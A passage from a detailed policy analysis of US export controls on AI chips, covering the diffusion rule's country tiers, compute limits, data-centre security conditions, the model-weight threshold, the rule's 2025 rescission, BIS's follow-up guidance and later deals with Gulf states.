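In that certificate, the owner promised not to rent out the chips, without permission from BIS, for training a controlled model for any company based outside Tier 1. A controlled model was, roughly, one with unpublished weights and at least 10^26 operations of training. A Japanese cloud company would therefore have needed permission to host such a run for a developer from Shanghai or Kuala Lumpur, but could have hosted a run of 9 × 10^25 operations without it. BIS had closed the rental gap described in the previous section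 only for the largest runs.

The rule is unclear about companies headquartered in a Tier 1 country that want to put chips in a Tier 2 country. An American company applying for an ordinary licence to put chips in Malaysia could cite a paragraph that presumes approval for any buyer with headquarters in Tier 1, but the next paragraph places shipments to Malaysia under a national limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a web page with answers to common questions, suggests that the second paragraph would have prevailed, since it counts any amount approved under a licence against the host country's limit.

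### Small orders

Small orders were the simplest way for a Tier 2 company to get chips. An exception for low processing performance allowed a buyer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. BIS said this was well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models and hoped ordinary business would continue much as before.

Several conditions made the exception harder to abuse. The limit applied to the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a company could not raise it by buying through subsidiaries, and it covered combined purchases from all suppliers. The seller had to ship directly to the owner, not through a distributor, and the owner could not use the exception to transfer the chips within the country. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit. BIS wanted notice of shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200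 H100s, and notice from any buyer that reached the annual maximum.

Small orders did not count towards the country's limit, as Harithas also notes, so thirty unrelated companies could together have imported more H100s in a year than the country's whole allocation under licences. But a developer who wanted to combine those chips would have had to rent from all thirty companies and connect their machines.

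### The country allocation

A Tier 2 buyer that wanted more than this, and had no special status, needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until it had licensed 790 million TPP for the country, after which it would apply a policy of denial. The 790 million was a total for 2025 to 2027. The regulation itself adds up everything licensed from 2025 onwards, although the introduction to the rule at one point describes the count as running by calendar year.

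Every Tier 2 country had the same allocation, so India had as much as Iceland. It was equivalent to 50,000 H100s, each counted as 15,800 units of total processing performance. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count against the allocation, which helped countries that had already bought heavily. If a chip failed, left the country or was lost, its share of the allocation could be used for another.

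The rule contained no method for dividing a country's allocation among buyers. BIS planned to publish each country's running total. Licences for these chips would generally last one year instead of the usual four, and each application needed a firm order, so a company could not reserve a large share years in advance. The first buyers with money and a signed contract would probably have taken most of the allocation.

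A government could have its country's allocation raised by up to 100 per cent if it assured the United States that it would protect the chips. Perkins Coie puts the doubled figure at 1.58 billion TPP, or roughly 100,000 high-end chips. BIS left the list of countries with higher allocations empty when it published the rule. It invited companies that wanted an increase to name officials in their own government for Washington to negotiate with, which would have led large chip buyers to lobby for an agreement with the United States.

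### National validated end users

Under the diffusion rule, the October 2024 programme for approving data centre operators became the main way to build a large cluster in a Tier 2 country. The rule also split the programme into a national and a universal version.

A national validated end user (national VEU) was a company that BIS had approved for one country, and it needed a separate approval for each additional country. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. An approved company got its own limit, which rose every quarter until 2027 and did not count against the host country's allocation.

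| Period | Limit per company and country (TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
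| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Each figure is the total the company could have installed at that time, not an extra amount for the quarter. Dividing the TPP figures by 15,825 per H100 gives exact round numbers, so BIS evidently chose numbers of H100s first and converted them to TPP.

BIS said it had studied the size of the clusters that developers use for the largest models and how fast those clusters were likely to grow. It set the limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought the most advanced models would need.

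The rule did not limit the number of national VEUs in a country. Four of them in Malaysia could together have held 1.28 million H100 equivalents in 2027, more than 25 times the country's basic allocation of 50,000. That allocation limited only companies that BIS had not vetted, so it was a poor guide to how much computing a Tier 2 country could eventually host.

Approval depended partly on the host government. Under the section on applications, Washington "may" seek assurances from that government first. For validated end users, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines made a company eligible only if the two governments had an arrangement, and BIS could revoke the company's status if either government ended it. A Malaysian operator that met every technical requirement could still have lost its access to chips if a diplomatic dispute ended the arrangement.

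### Universal validated end users

Only companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Tier 1 could apply for the universal version. The obvious candidates were the large American cloud companies. One approval would have let such a company build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, with no fixed limit on the number of chips. BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days, where appropriate, and asked for 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site.

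The limits took the form of shares of the company's total AI computing power, counting all the controlled chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- no more than 25 per cent outside Tier 1;
- no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside Tier 1;
- for American companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States.

A company that wanted to use its full 25 per cent had to spread it over at least four countries, since the limit of 7 per cent per country allowed only 21 per cent across three. Because the limits were proportional, installing more chips at home raised the number a company could install abroad. A company with a million H100 equivalents could put 70,000 in Malaysia. If it doubled its total by building only in Texas, it could put 140,000 in Malaysia.

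Only the 50 per cent limit required American companies to keep computing power in the United States specifically. British and Japanese companies had no equivalent obligation to their own countries. The rule set no limit for any single Tier 1 country, so an American company could have put the entire half it was allowed abroad in Norway.

### The security conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions for both kinds of VEU in 19 numbered paragraphs. The most detailed conditions concerned the data centre. The operator had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The operator also needed procedures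 to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

The operator had to vet everyone with access. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau could not enter unescorted, and people who had worked for companies from those places needed extra checks. The operator could have no ties to those countries' militaries. It also had to report even fairly small Chinese shareholdings and end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment made by Chinese companies. Harithas thought ending this dependence would be expensive for many Tier 2 companies, because they had bought Chinese networking equipment for its low price.

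Some conditions dealt with theft of weights over a network. An operator had to keep a controlled model's weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every interface. If somebody could copy out the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions. Copying one terabyte of weights continuously over six months requires only about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than almost any ordinary network connection.

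Other conditions were meant to stop chips from moving. VEUs still had to report twice a year, including the number of chips at each site, but only national VEUs still had to list their customers. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could prove that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since they would take too long if a chip had been moved to another continent.

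These requirements favoured large American companies. As Harithas observes, these companies already ran data centres to similar standards and had staff who dealt with export rules, while a new operator in Tier 2 would have had to set up most of this from scratch.

### Closed model weights and the limit of 10^26 operations

BIS also controlled model weights through a new entry, 4E091, which covered any model trained with 10^26 operations or more unless the developer had published its weights. Sending such weights to another country, or to another company within a foreign country, required a licence. BIS would presume denial for recipients based outside Tier 1. Companies based in Tier 1 could use an exception to the licence requirement, including at their sites in Tier 2 if the sites met the main security conditions. An American company could have stored a frontier model in its own data centre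 in Malaysia, but could not have given it to a Malaysian company. The rule placed no new restrictions on selling access to such models over the internet.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because companies already stored models below that level around the world, and foreign developers offered such models too. BIS expected the next generation of models to make it considerably easier to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Harithas puts GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at around 10^25 operations.

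The rule explained how to count. For each piece of training data, every weight in a simple network takes two operations as the data passes forward and four more as the error passes back. This gives:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × amount of data

A model with one trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. Later rounds of training also counted toward the total, but collecting and cleaning the data did not.

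Another provision covered models trained on data from other models. If a developer trained a small model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and more than a tenth of that training used unpublished data from a larger unpublished model trained with 8 × 10^25, BIS would add the two figures and the operations spent generating the data. The total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the developer would need a licence to export the small model. Without this provision, a company could have exported much of a large model's ability in a smaller one.

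The threshold could also rise. BIS excluded any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need, using the best published methods, to match the most capable open model. Stealing a model's weights brings little benefit if a better model is free to download. When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a much more capable one had appeared, the threshold would have risen for everyone. BIS specified that the threshold would not come back down when better methods reduced the compute needed for training.

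### The condition on training itself

The weight control applied to moving a finished model, but paragraph 7 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's VEU guidelines also restricted training. Without permission, a VEU could not train a model covered by 4E091 "in whole or in part" outside Tier 1, or rent out computing for such training to a company based outside Tier 1. Under the words "in part", an operator could not divide a run between Malaysia and Ireland. A VEU could add training to an existing controlled model, up to 25 per cent of the original operations, so a model that had taken 4 × 10^26 operations could have received another 10^26 in Tier 2.

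This restricted the act of training in a foreign country. BIS made the restriction a condition of a status that companies applied for to get chips, without claiming a general power to impose it. If companies violated the condition, BIS could withdraw the status, refuse later licences or seek penalties.

No such condition applied automatically to a company that bought chips under the country allocation. BIS could have written one into each licence, and it described the allocation as letting companies develop "any AI models short of the frontier". Without such a condition, a Malaysian licensee with enough chips could apparently have trained a controlled model, kept the weights in its own data centre and sold access to the model. It would have needed permission only to pass the weights to someone else or move them abroad.

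The treatment of open models was also uncertain. The guidelines state that they do not prevent a company from deliberately publishing weights, and published weights fall outside 4E091. But the weights are still unpublished during the training run, and the guidelines do not specify whether an operator could begin a run above the threshold by promising to release the result.

### How large a run the chips could have supported

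The conditions aside, the limits on chips translate into training runs by the method given earlier: 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days. For the country allocation of 790 million TPP:

790,000,000 ÷ 16 × 10^12 = 4.94 × 10^19 operations per second at peak

4.94 × 10^19 × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 operations

| Route in Tier 2 | H100 equivalents | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
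| Small orders, one year's purchases | 1,700 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Small orders, three years' purchases | 5,100 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Country allocation, doubled | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| National VEU, end of 2025 | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| National VEU, end of 2026 | 270,000 | 8.3 × 10^26 |
| National VEU, 2027 | 320,000 | 9.8 × 10^26 |

The figures are for a single developer with all the chips at one site. That assumption is reasonable for a national VEU but unlikely to hold for a country allocation, which every unvetted buyer in the country had to share.

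The largest training run the rule would have allowed an American cloud company depends on how many chips the company owns, because its limit was a percentage. The rule gives no totals for individual companies, so the following are examples.

| Company's total (H100 equivalents) | 7 per cent in one country | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 35,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 1 million | 70,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
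| 2 million | 140,000 | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| 5 million | 350,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

A training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s. A company with about 465,000 H100s in total could have done that run in a single Tier 2 country, where it was allowed to place 7 per cent of its chips. With more than about 4.6 million H100s, it could have placed more chips in that country than a national validated end user (VEU) could at its final limit.

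### Would these have been frontier runs?

The size of a frontier training run in 2025 can be judged by BIS's threshold of 10^26 operations or by its estimate of cluster sizes. If the limits for national VEUs were 12 months behind the frontier, the limit for early 2026 implies that BIS expected a frontier cluster in early 2025 to have 120,000 H100s, which could perform 3.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. By the same reasoning, it expected 270,000 H100s at the end of 2025, or 8.3 × 10^26 operations in the same period.

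The country allocation meets the first test but not the second. With all 50,000 chips, one developer could have trained a model well beyond the GPT-4 generation and somewhat above the legal line. Those chips would have equalled about 40 per cent of BIS's frontier cluster at the start of 2025 and less than a fifth by the end of the year. Once several buyers had divided the allocation, even a training run of 10^26 operations would have been difficult to complete within 90 days.

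A national VEU's final limit of 320,000 chips would have been more than enough for the frontier of 2025, but it could not have installed that many until 2027. At the end of 2025 it could have had 100,000. Harithas writes that 100,000 chips is three times the size of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which he calls the largest American cluster of 2024. But according to the news report he links to, Colossus came online with 100,000 H100s, so the two would have been about equal. A vetted company in Tier 2 would therefore have been roughly a year behind the leading American cluster, as BIS intended.

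The cloud company is the hardest to classify because the result depends on its total computing power. If it had one million H100 equivalents, its 7 per cent would have supported a training run above the legal threshold but well below the size BIS expected of frontier runs. If it had two million, the run could have exceeded BIS's figure for early 2025 but not its figure for the end of the year.

In December 2026, Anthropic reported that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. 50,000 H100s would now supply enough operations for such a run, as would a national VEU's allowance or 7 per cent of a cloud company's half a million H100 equivalents. Only the buyer relying on small orders would fall clearly short. Matching such a model would also require the developer's methods and data, and more chips for experiments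 before the final run.

On most of these routes, however, the limit on training was stricter than the limit on chips. A national VEU with 320,000 H100s could have performed 10^26 operations in about nine days. Paragraph 7 would then have required it to stop or ask BIS, unless the threshold had risen. BIS was prepared to let vetted companies own far more computing power than it would let them use for a single closed model, presumably because the same chips can serve customers and train many smaller models. In Tier 2's largest data centres, the barrier to frontier training would have been the operator's promise to comply, backed by inspections and the threat of losing future chips.

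That barrier would also have weakened as training became more efficient. Neither paragraph 7 nor the weight control covered a run below 10^26 operations, however capable the resulting model. If the rule had been in force in 2026, a national VEU in Malaysia could have trained a model using as many operations as most of that year's Claude models used, without asking the US government for permission.

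### What the rule would have done to the siting of clusters

Harithas expected the rule to direct advanced chips into a few channels that the United States could inspect. Cloud companies choose sites for cheap power, easy construction and subsidies, and the countries that offer these are not always close US allies. The rule would have let the companies build data centers there, but only with a limited share of their chips and under US security conditions.

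The shares that BIS required of each of the largest American companies almost matched the industry's existing distribution of capacity. Harithas cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis that placed over 50 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity in the United States and more than 75 per cent in Tier 1 as a whole. In plans up to 2027, North America had roughly four times the capacity of the Asia-Pacific region, and roughly four times that of Europe and the Middle East combined. On these figures, the rule would have moved few existing clusters. Its main effect would have been to keep the pattern from changing, for example by stopping an American company from shifting most of its growth to the Gulf.

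Individual countries differed widely from the averages. Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data centre capacity by 2026, according to Harithas, and India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates had also based their plans on importing more chips. Their governments could still have attracted large clusters, most easily by inviting an American cloud company, whose chips would not have counted against the country's allocation. Local operators would have had to share that allocation of 50,000 H100 equivalents or go through vetting. The rule would have affected who owned Tier 2 clusters at least as much as how many there were.

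Harithas also argued that the limits would shrink over time. A limit of 50,000 H100s is equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 GB300s, and he expected the number to fall by half again by 2027 as hardware improved. The computing power allowed would have stayed the same, however, because the limits were set in TPP rather than in number of chips. A country with 13,000 GB300s could perform about as many operations as one with 50,000 H100s, and would have fewer machines to house and connect. But it would have fallen further behind Tier 1, where companies could keep adding chips without limit.

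Harithas worried more about how Tier 2 governments would respond to being kept a generation behind. He doubted that China could supply them in the short term, because Huawei was one or two generations behind Nvidia in performance and manufacturing. He thought some of them were more likely to slowly build middling chips, data centres and models of their own, good enough for most uses and outside American control, than to break openly with Washington. Open models would help them, because the rule did not cover published weights, even those trained on American chips. This exemption would have given Tier 2 developers a legal reason to publish, and Harithas feared that China, as the largest contributor of open models, would benefit most.

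The rule restricted frontier training in allied countries much less. An American company with a million H100 equivalents could have put 500,000 of them in Norway and performed 1.5 × 10^27 operations there in 90 days, 50% more than a national VEU at its final limit. A Norwegian company could have done the same without having to keep any of its chips in the United States. BIS accepted this because it was concerned about theft and diversion to China, and Norway is a low risk for both. But the rule would also have allowed chips to go to Norway if a developer had wanted to train there to avoid an American safety review.

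## May 2025: why the diffusion rule was withdrawn and what guidance replaced it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with it. It announced the decision in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement. The same week, President Trump announced AI agreements with Gulf states. With the announcement of the rescission, BIS also issued three guidance documents on AI training, the diversion of chips and the use of Chinese chips.

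### The case against the rule and the replies to it

The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Kessler called the Biden administration's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The department gave no estimate of the costs and did not discuss the rule's main purpose, which was to limit where developers could train the largest models. Morrison Foerster writes that the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, and the department's reasons closely matched their objections.

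Nvidia was the most prominent corporate critic, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export controls. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, argued in January 2025 that the rule would control technology already common in gaming computers and would weaken American companies without improving security. BIS had answered part of this in the rule, which targeted data centre chips and let a Tier 2 company buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Nvidia's more serious argument was about competition. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the withdrawal that the United States should spread its technology as fast as it could, because other countries could supply AI hardware too.

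Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote shortly before the rule came out that it would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80 per cent and hand it to Chinese ones. His claim is hard to reconcile with the figures Harithas cited, in which Tier 1 had more than 75 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. Most companies there could have kept buying chips without limit.

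Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in January that the company could meet the rule's security standards, but in February he objected to its limits on quantity. He argued that customers in Tier 2 countries could not be sure of getting the computing power they would need later and might turn to China, as many countries had done for 5G networks. Defenders of the rule could reply that China had few advanced chips to sell. Harithas, who had his own doubts about the rule, did not expect China to supply these countries in the short term. Smith's objection is still the hardest of the companies' arguments to dismiss, because a government choosing a supplier for the next ten years has to look beyond the short term.

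Among AI developers, Anthropic defended the rule. In April 2025 it urged the administration to keep the tiers and to lower the number of chips that Tier 2 buyers could get without a licence, because smugglers could split a large order into small ones. It also asked for more funding for BIS and for a way to let countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements with Washington. Both sides had a financial interest, since Nvidia and Oracle stood to lose sales and limits on foreign clusters would have held back some of Anthropic's competitors.

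The rule also divided the European Union, with ten members in Tier 1 and seventeen, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, in Tier 2. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day BIS released it. They said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that selling it chips without limits was in America's interest. Despite the EU's single market, a Polish cloud company could not have used the exception for unlimited imports even for a data centre in France, because its headquarters were in Tier 2.

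BIS had chosen Tier 1 partly by how well each government prevented diversion, and national authorities enforce export law in the EU, so judging members separately made some sense. Defenders could add that 50,000 H100s was far more than most of the seventeen EU members outside Tier 1 were likely to need soon. Neither argument resolved the complaint about status, because Poland, a NATO ally, still had the same allocation as Yemen.

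BIS abandoned the rule before its limits applied to anyone, so there is no record of how Tier 2 buyers would have responded.

### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

A press release could not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS did not publish a regulation removing it until November 2026. Until then, an exporter who looked up Malaysia would have found a licence requirement for H100s that BIS had said it would not enforce. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking, quotes the government's spring 2025 agenda, in which BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the rule. That left open which parts might survive. A final rule reached the White House for review in February 2026, but BIS had issued no replacement by early June.

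The worst confusion concerned Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to export advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the buyer was in another country. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved this requirement into the same paragraph as its new worldwide requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, some sellers wondered whether the older requirement had gone too. The requirement for the weaker chips in 3A090.b had not moved. On the most permissive reading, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could have bought H100s without a licence but needed one for slower chips.

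BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that non-enforcement had never covered sales to these companies, because the license requirement was older than the diffusion rule. A follow-up in June confirmed that the requirement also applied to servers containing the chips. The news outlet NTD reported in *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) that sellers might have been supplying Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia for almost a year, though nobody knew how many.

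BIS let those sales stand and told "bona fide" data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that BIS did not define "bona fide".

It was also unclear whether Commerce could legally stop enforcing the rule without submitting that decision to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, before the rule can take effect. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether this requirement applied to the withdrawal. Commerce replied that it had only begun to rescind the rule and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement. It compared its decision to a 2018 Justice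 Department memorandum on prosecuting people who entered the country illegally, which GAO had not treated as a rule that Congress must review.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May 2026, agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final. But it found that the blanket decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress. The 2018 memorandum had left everyone's legal duties unchanged, whereas Commerce had in effect suspended licensing and reporting duties for a whole industry. Commerce had also written that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which supported GAO's finding.

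The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that no valid action had exempted companies from it. But GAO cannot make BIS enforce a rule, so Rosenbaum and Levitt expected the practical effect to be small. A cautious company still had reason to worry that a later administration might take a different view of shipments made in the meantime.

### The policy statement on chips used to train AI models

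Of the three guidance documents, a two-page policy statement came closest to controlling training itself. BIS (2025) described it as an update to earlier, unnamed advisory opinions, which probably included those of 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export. BIS used the statement to explain how the existing "catch-all" controls apply to training, without adding to the regulations. These controls can require a licence for an otherwise unrestricted transaction if someone knows that it will serve certain dangerous purposes.

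BIS listed the activities that may need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider or anyone else, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau;
- transferring chips already in a data centre to a new user or use, knowing that the recipient will train models for such a company;
- as a US person, providing support or doing any work, knowing that it will or may assist such training.

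A further condition in every case is that the person knows the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence end use or user. In the EAR, a military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, which is a much smaller group than the armed forces as a whole.

For example, suppose that in 2025 a Taiwanese manufacturer sold servers to an independent operator in Malaysia, knowing that the operator would use them to train a chatbot for a company in Shanghai. That knowledge alone would not have created a licence requirement under the statement. The manufacturer would have needed a licence if it also knew that the model was for, say, an army unit that analyses intercepted communications.

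| Activity outside D:5 countries and Macau | Could the catch-all controls require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A seller supplies chips for training a commercial model for a Chinese company | no, unless the seller knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use |
| A seller supplies chips for training a model that it knows is for Chinese military intelligence | yes |
| An operator knowingly transfers chips it already has to a user training such a model | yes |
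| A French company trains a frontier model for its own commercial use | no |
| An American engineer knowingly helps a Chinese company train a model for military intelligence, on any chips | yes |

BIS defined training as feeding a model large quantities of data and using optimisation algorithms to improve it, with no minimum number of operations. The diffusion rule's condition for approved data centres, by contrast, had restricted closed models above 10^26 operations, whatever their purpose. Under the policy statement, a developer could train the world's largest commercial model in Malaysia without a licence, while a supplier might need one for a far smaller model meant to help design nuclear weapons. The statement also omits inference, the running of finished models, although BIS had mentioned it in its press release.

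Almost everything therefore depends on what BIS can prove about a person's knowledge. The law firm Hughes Hubbard points out that all three documents rely on the EAR's full definition of knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability. BIS can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so a cloud provider cannot protect itself by refusing to ask who its customer is.

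The purpose of a general model is hard to establish, because a developer can sell it to schools, banks and an army, and may not have decided on its customers when training starts. In 2022 BIS avoided a similar problem by requiring a licence for every shipment of the most capable chips to China, whoever the buyer was. For training in third countries, the 2025 statement again made the controls depend on what the seller knew.

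The statement may have deterred more training than it restricted. The law firm Morrison Foerster advised in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that the guidance raised the standard of care expected from the industry, although it was not regulation. A supplier that could not rule out a military use might turn the customer away. But the rental gap stayed open until November 2026, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

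The part about US persons applies most widely because, like the 2022 control on support for Chinese chipmaking, it does not depend on where the hardware came from. An American engineer at a Singaporean cloud company, or an American cloud company with a data centre in Johor, could need a licence to help with a training run on Chinese processors. The person need only know that the work "may assist" the training, though the condition about weapons and military intelligence still applies.

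BIS also warned that it might add a foreign company to the Entity List for training models that could support these uses for Chinese clients, even if the company had broken no rule. The government can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities are contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, and it does not have to prove what the company knew. Losing access to American chips could harm a data centre operator that depends on Nvidia more than a fine would.

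### The guidance on diversion

The second document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), sets out how sellers should look for customers who intend to pass chips on or use them for prohibited training. BIS listed 11 warning signs. Some suggest a sham buyer, such as a residential address for a large order or a data centre whose operator cannot confirm that it has enough power and cooling. Others would fit many honest businesses, such as the customer having received no advanced chips before October 2022, which is true of any cloud company founded since then.

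BIS advised closer scrutiny of data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can power about 7,800 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, as assumed earlier, these chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. This is more than twice the level above which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities, but less than a quarter of the diffusion rule's threshold for model weights.

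The paperwork BIS suggested goes further than its policy statement. BIS recommended that sellers ask cloud providers to attest that they are not giving access to advanced chips for training models on behalf of companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The attestation makes no exception for commercial models. BIS also treated it as a warning sign if a provider could not confirm that its users were not headquartered in China. BIS was using sellers' fear of liability to discourage business it had not prohibited. For example, a Malaysian provider could lawfully rent chips to a Shanghai developer for an ordinary commercial training run, but a careful supplier would not sell to that provider.

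### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

In the third document, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS claimed authority over AI chips that no American company had designed, made or sold. The guidance covers any chip that meets the limits in 3A090 and comes from a company based in a D:5 country or Macau. It names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. General Prohibition 10, a long-standing part of the EAR, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred or will occur in connection with it.

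BIS considered it likely that Chinese companies had designed these chips with American software or technology, or that factories had made them on machines derived from American technology. If so, the chips are subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule. The designer would probably have needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. A licence might also have been necessary because Huawei is on the Entity List. BIS inferred that companies without these licences had probably broken the law in making the chips, and that anyone who used the chips could be breaking it too.

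BIS then supplied the knowledge that the prohibition requires by announcing a "high probability" that producers of these chips had needed licences. This made it hard for any later buyer to plead ignorance. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes the guidance as notice to companies in the United States and abroad. Buyers were to confirm with their suppliers that the necessary licences existed, but few suppliers of Chinese AI chips were likely to be able to show this. BIS promised not to act against those who obtained a chip solely to test its capabilities. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that the guidance amounted to a ban on using the named chips, for Americans and foreigners alike.

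On paper, this restricts training more broadly than the policy statement does. A Malaysian company that trains a model for Malaysian hospitals on Ascend 910Cs risks a violation because it is using the chips, regardless of the model's purpose or whether the company has a Chinese customer. But BIS's claim to authority depends on how the chip was made. The claim would fail if the producer used no controlled American technology, software or equipment, and BIS published no evidence about the production of any particular chip.

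BIS softened its public wording within days. Its first press release announced guidance that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) recorded an updated release on 16 May. The version now on BIS's website warns only of "the risks of using" Chinese advanced chips. The guidance itself still contains the presumption against the three Ascend models and the threat of fines and imprisonment.

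China's Ministry of Commerce said the new wording did not change the substance. On 21 May it warned that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measure might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A data centre operator with business in both countries could face American penalties for using Ascend chips and Chinese penalties for refusing them on Washington's instructions.

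## May 2025 to late 2026: exports by negotiated deal and where large clusters were built

The Trump administration replaced the diffusion rule's general limits with agreements negotiated with individual governments, and then approved chips for individual companies. Under the diffusion rule, an official in Riyadh or Nairobi could have looked up how many chips the country's companies could import through 2027. After May 2025, the number depended on what that country's government offered in return, and the two sides published few of the terms.

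The 2023 licence requirements largely determined which countries had to negotiate for US chips. They covered the Gulf states but not Malaysia or its neighbours, so the first big agreements were with the Gulf states.

### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States and places it under a new agreement between the two governments. G42, which had already accepted American conditions in its 2024 deal with Microsoft, leads the project with American partners. The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

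Egan wrote in July 2025 that Washington had also agreed to enable the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, but that the details and security measures were still under development. If all were GB300s, each year's imports would equal about 1.9 million H100s by Harithas's ratio. That is six times the total that a national validated end user could have held in 2027 under the diffusion rule.

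In return, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres built by Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports these terms. The White House said the Emirates had committed to funding data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. It also said the Emirates would bring its national security rules closer to American ones to stop chips from being diverted.

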